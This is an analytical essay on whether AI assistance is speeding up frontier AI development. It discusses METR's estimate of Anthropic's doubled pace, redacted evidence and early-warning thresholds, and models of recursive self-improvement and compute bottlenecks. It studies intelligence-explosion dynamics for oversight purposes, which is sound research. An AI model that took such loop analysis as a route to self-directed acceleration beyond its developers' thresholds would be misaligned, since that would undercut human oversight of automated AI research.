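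METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress mainly with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

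The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable analytical choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that the drop may be because earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. The objection that index points may not represent equal amounts of progress also applies here.

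Much of the case for acceleration depends on models that the public couldn't use when METR measured them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic's published document on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. As thezvi acknowledges, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The internal results make that view much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test those models.

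METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in model improvement, though other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the ordinary way to speed up model improvement, didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute may well have kept growing, but its growth didn't speed up enough to explain the change.

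That 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If the old rate counts as 1 and the new one as 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of it. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR had no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against, so it had to estimate the 80% by judgement, and it calls the figure substantially uncertain.

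METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, according to thezvi, so it's less likely that the team's expectations biased the result.

Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates. In interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat service, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because one person's speed isn't the same as the company's.

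To illustrate the second reason, suppose an advance used to take 100 days, and 55 of those went to steps that a model now makes 12 times faster. If nothing else gets faster, those steps now take fewer than 5 days and the rest still take 45. The total falls to about 50 days, so the pace only doubles. Honest reports of a twelvefold gain could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate, though there is no evidence that the work actually divides this way.

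There is also good reason to doubt that people can judge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, a Japanese account of the trial, says that the 16 participants believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the mistaken self-assessment is harder to dismiss. METR has no reliable newer figure because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI, and these may be the people whom it helps most (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Before its visit, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, in a May review of an earlier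 Anthropic risk report.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. The researchers did see "signs of life", and METR expects such contributions to play a larger role soon. METR also found no strong evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

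Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The published evidence may be weaker or stronger than the withheld evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

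Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Secrecy that protects a lead therefore also keeps outsiders from checking how large it is. McCandlish accepted that withholding this information makes METR's work harder to verify, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

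Anthropic's earlier public account had been more modest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

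The difference between slightly under two and slightly over two is well within the error of any of these methods, but it matters because Anthropic has set thresholds in advance to warn of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold.

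The dispute continued when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a variant of Model 3. Anthropic decided that the model didn't reach its threshold for automated research. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that nobody could be confident of this after METR's report. METR's estimate refers to Model 4, and the Model 3 that METR examined was an early version, stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The estimate therefore doesn't apply directly to Mythos 5.2, but thezvi considers the two models close enough for the objection to stand.

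### The self that improves

After a round of this loop, the model that wrote the code normally has the same weights as before, but the company has a new model, better training software, and a record of which ideas worked and which failed. Its researchers have also learned more about when to trust the model's results. All of this goes into the next round, so the system that improves itself is the whole laboratory, including its models, people and chips.

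METR's figure of 1.9 describes the pace of that whole arrangement, not how fast any model improves itself. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips, and the figure doesn't show that it would.

Norrland's models are doing a growing share of the work inside the laboratory, and they may move quickly from assisting with research to leading it. Without the researchers, the models could still write code and run experiments, but nobody could yet rely on them to choose the right changes for the next large training run.

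## When improvement feeds itself

If better models make Norrland's researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner and makes them faster again. This process may not keep accelerating, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Its pace also depends on how quickly the remaining ones get harder to find.

### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the system's resistance to being improved:

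$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Bostrom calls the effort *O* "optimization power" and the resistance *R* "recalcitrance". Effort can come from a team of researchers, the system itself, or both. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) writes the combined effort as $\alpha I + \beta$, where *β* is the team's contribution and $\alpha I$ is the system's own, which rises with its intelligence. If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, gaining more each year than the year before. This growth is the basis for Bostrom's explosion.

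But resistance may rise as well. Suppose each extra unit of intelligence adds 6 units of effort and 3 units of resistance. As the system becomes more intelligent, its rate of improvement approaches 6/3, or 2 units a year, so it keeps improving indefinitely without an intelligence explosion.

Benthall argues that resistance is high, at least for prediction, which he considers a critical part of intelligence. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from better assumptions, or by getting better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and hardware limits their speed. The only intelligent way for it to improve its starting assumptions is to learn from data, and new data has to come from the outside world. He concludes that a system can't set off an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own code and would mainly need faster hardware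 and better data. He doesn't regard the argument as decisive.

The main weakness of Benthall's argument is that it establishes limits without showing how far away they are. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so algorithms still had plenty of room for improvement in 2019. Benthall's argument works better against a machine sealed in a room than against a laboratory like Norrland, which can buy more chips and data.

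Benthall also points out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or resistance, so nobody can test the ratio by measuring them.

### The loop, one arrow at a time

Cunningham and colleagues replace these quantities with ones that a laboratory could in principle measure. They start with the effect of research on algorithmic efficiency. When efficiency doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. Past improvements can make the next one easier, by providing better tools, or harder, by using up the good ideas. Economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

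A second arrow runs from efficiency to capability, because a laboratory with better algorithms can train a more capable model on the same chips. The third runs from capability back to research effort, since a more capable model can do work that would otherwise need extra researchers. That effort raises efficiency again, which closes the loop.

Each arrow has a strength, called an elasticity: the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The strengths multiply around the loop, because each arrow acts on the change that the previous one passed along. AI progress can speed up with no growth in outside inputs if

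$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\text{effort's response to capability}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{capability's response to efficiency}} > 1$$

Here *A* is efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which researchers add to it, *C* is capability and *R* is now research effort, not resistance. Effort combines human work, AI work and the compute used for experiments. The numerator of the first term is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when effort rises by 1%. The denominator accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ were 1, constant effort would keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. The further it falls below 1, the more effort each additional percentage gain requires.

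Suppose Norrland stops hiring and buying chips, and its efficiency takes 12 months to double. If the product of the three terms is below 1, progress slows, and the next doubling might take 14 months and the one after that 16. If the product is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If it is above 1, the doublings might take 12 months, then 10, then a little over 8. If each doubling took five-sixths as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into six years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical extreme, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real laboratory could reach infinite capability, so at least one of the arrows would have to weaken first.

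Bostrom's case with constant resistance belongs in the middle regime. Growth is exponential, which Benthall provisionally accepts as an explosion, but the percentage growth rate never rises. In the newer model, this case marks the boundary between growth that fizzles and growth that accelerates.

### What one more point is worth

Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of the three terms. They calculate the first, the return to research, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort has also tripled each year, which makes the first term 1.

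Comparing models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a value of about 6.5 for the third term, assuming that an efficiency gain is worth as much as an equal increase in compute. At that value, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and a single point requires an efficiency gain of about 15%.

They have almost no evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

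To see why this is the break-even point, suppose a researcher at Norrland finds a way to make training 15% more efficient, and the next model scores one point higher. If that point raises research effort by 15%, then at a return of 1, the extra effort makes training another 15% more efficient, which adds another point, and so on. If the point raises research effort by only 10%, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

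They roughly estimate the actual value by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a survey for the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. If 16 points multiply productivity by four, each point multiplies it by $4^{1/16}$, or about 1.09. This 9% gain per point is well below 15%, and it implies that the product of the three terms is about 0.56.

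Even 9% a point is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and researchers' work is only part of research effort. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers' work also accounts for a third of effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3% a point. The survey was also about a different model from the one behind the 16-point figure.

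However, an average over 16 points may hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest points to be worth more than the early ones, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The loop could therefore reach the threshold soon even if the average is still well below it.

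The first term is uncertain enough to reverse the conclusion. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. A 2026 estimate for the whole development process puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% figure would already exceed. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth in pre-training efficiency for the largest models, raises the threshold to about 18%.

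Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency hasn't kept up with research effort, the return to research is now below 1. The calibration gives a reasonable first guess that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop.

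### Reading METR's doubling

METR's visit to Anthropic was mostly after this work. METR found that the pace had nearly doubled, but Anthropic's computing resources were still growing, so the finding doesn't show that the loop has crossed its threshold.

A loop well below the threshold can double the pace. Suppose the product of the three terms is 0.5, and that Norrland's hiring and chip purchases would by themselves add 10 points a year to its models' scores. The better models then help researchers to add another 5 points, those 5 lead to 2.5 more, and so on. The total approaches 20. For any constant product *p* below 1, the loop eventually multiplies the pace by

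$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

With a product of 0.56, the pace would eventually be about 2.3 times what it would be without the loop. METR's result is therefore close to what a loop of the strength estimated by Cunningham and colleagues could produce, although that loop would need many rounds of development to reach its full effect. If Norrland then stopped adding staff and chips, its progress would slow.

Anthropic's threshold also concerns speed. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. A company could pass that point with a loop only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires, so passing it wouldn't show that the loop could sustain itself. The threshold is still a sensible place for a warning, because safety work has to keep up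 with fast progress whatever causes it.

METR attributes most of the extra speed to AI, which makes it harder to argue that the middle term is close to zero. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That supports the view that AI is now helping substantially, but it doesn't show which side of the threshold the loop is on, because feedback on either side could keep progress faster than before.

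The staff polls are more direct evidence about the middle term. Anthropic's employees reported about twice as much benefit from the latest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5. If the new model scored less than about five points higher, the reported benefit would have grown by more than 15% with each point. But METR gives the polls very little weight, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in his statement printed by ETV Bharat that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

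Forecasts of what comes next therefore differ widely. The blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. He also quotes METR, which concludes only that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. METR's conclusion fits the evidence better, because a loop of fixed strength below the threshold would raise the pace to a higher level and leave it there. The pace would keep rising only if the loop strengthened or were already above the threshold, and one doubling can't show whether either is true.

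Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a test that measures work instead of time. A system passes if it helps make a successor that can achieve a comparable improvement with less work, and the successors keep doing the same. If Norrland once used 1,000 hours of computation for an improvement and now uses 5,000 for a comparable one, but runs so many copies that it finishes in half the time, its progress has sped up even though improvement has become harder. Sunehag thinks AI progress could accelerate in this way as laboratories shift work from people to machines.

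### Why a spurt can end

Even a loop above the threshold may stay there only briefly. AI is likely to improve some parts of model development much more than others, and the neglected parts then come to dominate the cost. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes whose compute costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

*A* is overall efficiency, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose each process uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. When AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, that process uses 5 units instead of 50. The total falls from 100 to 55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Another tenfold gain reduces the second process to 0.5 units and the total to 50.5, which raises overall efficiency by only 9%. Further progress on the second process cannot bring the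 total below 50.

At the start, a 1% gain in the second process raised overall efficiency by half a per cent. After the first tenfold gain, another 1% gain adds only about 0.09%, and after the second, about 0.01%. An engineer who watched only the second process would see large gains throughout, but the laboratory's overall efficiency would rise quickly only for a short time. Another spurt would require AI to start improving the first process.

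A spurt can also end because a process is close to its limit. If a chip-level program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a much better programmer can make it at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of many thousands and may still have much room to improve.

A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe looks like such a spurt on a small scale. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Interviews with human contributors suggested that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars in a run. This result comes from one run, and better agents or a different task might well give another. It does match the "apple-picking" account of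 AI research, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle to find the harder ones.

Acceleration can also come from a new method without a strong loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The gains from such a method may shrink once everyone has adopted it. Epoch published the paper in April, before METR's visit, so it doesn't explain the later data from Anthropic's unreleased models.

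### Narrow and broad gains

AI tends to help most where a computer can easily check the result, and this affects which capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, which matters for most of the economy. They admit the division is too clean, because a model that gets better at optimising algorithms will probably also get better at mathematics and at coding in general. But only narrow capability has to feed back into research. The ability of Norrland's models to make training more efficient could improve ever faster, while their ability to run a hospital ward improved no faster than before.

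Broad capability accelerates only if efficiency gains keep carrying over into it. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up further efficiency gains by 1.1%, counting all the feedback. Efficiency then accelerates, because 1.1 is above 1. Suppose also that each 1% rise in efficiency shrinks the benefit of further efficiency to broad capability by 0.2%. In the model, the figure for broad capability is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so broad capability doesn't accelerate. This could happen if hospital work, for example, needed data that better algorithms couldn't replace.

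METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it is mainly evidence about narrow capability. Infobae reports that METR warned its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

Evidence from the wider economy is even harder to interpret. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This could mean that AI's gains are narrow, or that firms have been slow to adopt something broadly useful.

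Gains in one area may spread to others. An AI system working to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Either could overcome the shortage of data that had held back hospital work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but leave open how much its gains would spread.

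### Software on a fixed stock of chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson take the possibility of a runaway more seriously in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They think it plausible that at a later stage, when AI has taken over AI research, better software could go on producing better software at an accelerating rate, even without more chips.

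This conclusion and the 9% estimate concern different stages, so they could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the middle term in a second way, which shows how. Earlier research implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. How much this adds to total research effort depends on how much of that effort comes from AI, which they measure by AI's share of research spending.

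If running AI takes 10% of the research budget, one more point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, far below the 15% threshold. If it takes the whole budget, the point adds 15% to 30%, which meets or exceeds the threshold. Even if the whole-budget figure is 30%, AI would need about half the budget for the loop to sustain itself. No public data show the current share, though OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is rising quickly there.

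This calculation is weak evidence. The 15% to 30% range combines two sets of estimates, based on different tasks and different generations of models, and one set dates from 2023. In the extreme case, the whole research budget is also spent on running AI, which leaves nothing for experiments. If researchers, human or AI, need to test their ideas on large numbers of chips, the loop will be weaker than calculated. Much of the disagreement about a software-only explosion is over how much progress clever researchers can make with fewer experiments.

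Full automation wouldn't be enough on its own. AI systems doing the research can run out of easy ideas too, so the product of the three terms can stay below 1.

### Delays, losses and linked laboratories

A gain has to survive testing, review and training before it can help anyone build the next model, and all of that takes time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds these losses and delays into a model with a "reproduction number", similar to the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

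$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if laboratories could use all of it. *χ*, which Burtsev calls closure, is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process, and *σ* is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the expression is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

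Suppose a slightly better model could raise Norrland's research productivity by 30%, but only half of its contributions get through testing and into the next model. Productivity then rises by 15%. If the same gain makes the next improvement 12% harder, the reproduction number is 15/12, or 1.25. If the model then writes more code than Norrland's reviewers can handle, and only 30% of its contributions get through, the number falls to 0.75, even though the model is as capable as before. Keeping people in the process doesn't necessarily lower closure if they can evaluate the work efficiently.

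The delay limits how fast a runaway can be. If each round multiplies a gain by 1.5 and takes six months, the gain can't grow by more than half every six months. More staff and chips can bring Norrland closer to that limit, but only a shorter development cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise it. In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore advance quickly without having passed the threshold, and it can also pass the threshold without anybody noticing for a while.

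Burtsev also assumes that each general approach to AI has a limit, and that progress gets harder as researchers approach it. A loop can rise above the threshold and later fall below it again, unless a new approach moves the limit. In his simulations, he changes only the strength of the feedback, *a*:

| Feedback strength | Reproduction number above 1? | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
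|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | Never | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | For a time, ending before AGI | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | Yes, until after AGI | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | Yes, until after superintelligence | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the first row to match surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050, and he placed AGI and superintelligence at arbitrary points, 50% and 80% of the way to the limit. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback either, so these dates are not forecasts. Comparing the rows still shows how feedback changes the timing. With a strength of 0.5, superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback, even though gains never grow from one cycle to the next.

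Laboratories also learn from each other, which matters most to whether there would be one machine with one owner. Suppose Norrland and a competitor each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither can sustain an acceleration alone. If learning from the other's advances adds 0.4 to each, the reproduction number for the pair is 1.1. In Burtsev's scenario of open exchange between laboratories that are all below the threshold, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for laboratories that keep their work mostly to themselves. He chose the numbers for both scenarios, so they show only that an acceleration could depend on several laboratories at once, not that openness would be faster in practice. If it did depend on several, Norrland would own only part of the system that was improving itself.

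## How far compute limits the loop

When Norrland learns of a competitor's advance, it still has to test the idea on its own models, and tests need chips. Suppose Norrland's models start producing ten times as many ideas for better training as its researchers did. Each idea needs a trial run, and the data centre has room for only 20 a week, which the researchers were already filling. If the new ideas are no better on average than the old ones, Norrland improves its training no faster than before. The extra thinking helps only if the models can pick out the better ideas in advance, learn more from each run or make the runs smaller.

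### Trading thought for chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

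Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula in which this elasticity stays constant, known as CES (constant elasticity of substitution):

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*F* is research effort, *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour (human or AI), *γ* is the weight on compute and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. When *σ* is 0, effort equals the scarcer input, so extra labour is useless without extra compute.

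In this example, labour and compute have equal weights and both start at 1. If labour rises to 10 while compute stays fixed, effort rises to $(0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{10})^2$, or about 4.3, when the elasticity is 2, and to $1/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 1.8, when it is 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
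| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, Norrland can never double its research effort by adding AI researchers, and the first tenfold increase in their number takes it most of the way to that limit. An elasticity only a little below 1 limits research much less. Davidson (2025) calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that at about 0.83, software progress would speed up roughly 30-fold at most, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers.

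The elasticity also determines how the middle term of the self-sustaining condition, the response of research effort to better models, changes as labour grows. In the example, the first 1% of extra labour adds about 0.5% to effort whether the elasticity is 2 or 0.5. Once labour has grown tenfold, another 1% adds about 0.76% at an elasticity of 2 and only 0.09% at 0.5. The loop therefore gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research if the elasticity is 2, but fades if it is 0.5.

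Whitfill and Wu work out when better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could produce explosive growth. They assume that researchers improve algorithms at a rate proportional to $A^{\phi}F^{\lambda}$, where *A* is the quality of existing algorithms. The exponent *φ* captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and *λ* captures how much extra effort helps. What explosive growth requires then depends on the elasticity of substitution:

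| Elasticity of substitution | What must exceed 1 |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\phi + \lambda$ |
| Exactly 1 | $\phi + (1-\gamma)\lambda$ |
| Below 1 | $\phi$ alone |

When the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. An explosion would then require discoveries to make later discoveries easier so quickly that a fixed team of people could set it off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. When the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion no longer depends on compute, and earlier research suggests that the remaining requirement could be met.

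In the borderline case, where the elasticity is 1, compute sets no ceiling but can still matter a lot. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the return to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using counts of published papers to represent effort. Their central estimates were above 1, the level needed for an explosion if compute didn't matter, though with very wide uncertainty. But they guess that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending. At an elasticity of 1, that would leave labour with only a third of the weight, so the estimates have to be divided by three, which puts them all below 1.

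### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when the price of compute falls by 1% relative to pay. They estimated it at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. At that value, AI labour could replace a great deal of compute.

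They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. In this second version, the input that combines with labour is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of its largest models:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The factor *x* accounts for trials smaller than the real training run. If a run a thousandth the size is informative enough, *x* is 1,000. Compute got cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra labour almost useless without extra experiments.

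These figures can't show which version is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not be affected, because the method depends on changes. If the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The problem is worse for the second estimate, because assuming a fixed ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data contain no variation in the input that matters most.

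The first version is based on better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. Chips got cheaper, training runs got larger and staffs grew at the same time, so their effects are very hard to separate with data from only four companies.

The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. A different calculation lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. They call their results across checks qualitatively similar, although this drop crosses the threshold. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.89, unlimited labour could still multiply research effort by about 300 before reaching the ceiling.

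A reader of Davidson's post instead took the same history as evidence against a low elasticity. The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by several orders of magnitude, so if the elasticity were low, one of the two should have become a hard bottleneck by now. Davidson accepted this as a good reason to put the elasticity above about 0.83 when the input is raw compute. He thought the argument was weaker when the input is near-frontier experiments, so the dispute depends largely on how big an experiment has to be.

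### Testing the limit directly

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much each improves the software. Laboratories normally give the most chips to their most promising projects, so without random budgets it would be hard to separate the effect of the chips from the quality of the ideas. If teams with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, compute would be a weak limit.

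To estimate the elasticity itself, a laboratory would need to vary labour as well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such a trial cheaper. Their cheapest option is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' guesses would have to be very accurate, because with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises effort by 46% at an elasticity of 2 and by 33% at 0.5. A tenfold change in labour would separate the two cases much more clearly.

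Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to take algorithms that work in small training runs and try them in progressively larger ones. If most of the gains persist at larger scales, laboratories can do much of their research with little compute. But a test at the scale of a leading model needs about as much compute as training one, so very few organisations could finish the experiment.

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips would have to wait for results. Ho and Whitfill point out that no number of brilliant researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. The CES formula leaves out these constraints, so it treats a million researchers working for a day much like a thousand working for years.

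### Gains that appear mainly in large runs

There is some evidence on how algorithms carry over from small runs to large ones. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Altogether, the tested changes made training only 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM, an older type of network. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

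Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If the trend held at 2023 training budgets, the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as the Transformer.

The other large gain came from dividing compute better between a bigger model and more training data. A widely cited rule from 2020 favoured bigger models, but a 2022 study found that the two should grow equally. By 2023, that correction provided another factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements contributed a factor of about 2.6, bringing the total gain to roughly 3,360-fold. The two gains that grow with scale account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

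Such gains make progress depend on bigger training runs. If Norrland stopped buying chips, its models might still invent an architecture as important as the Transformer, but Norrland could use only the part of the benefit that appears at its existing scale. It might also fail to recognise the invention, because a design that would be far better in a huge run may look only slightly better, or even worse, in a small trial.

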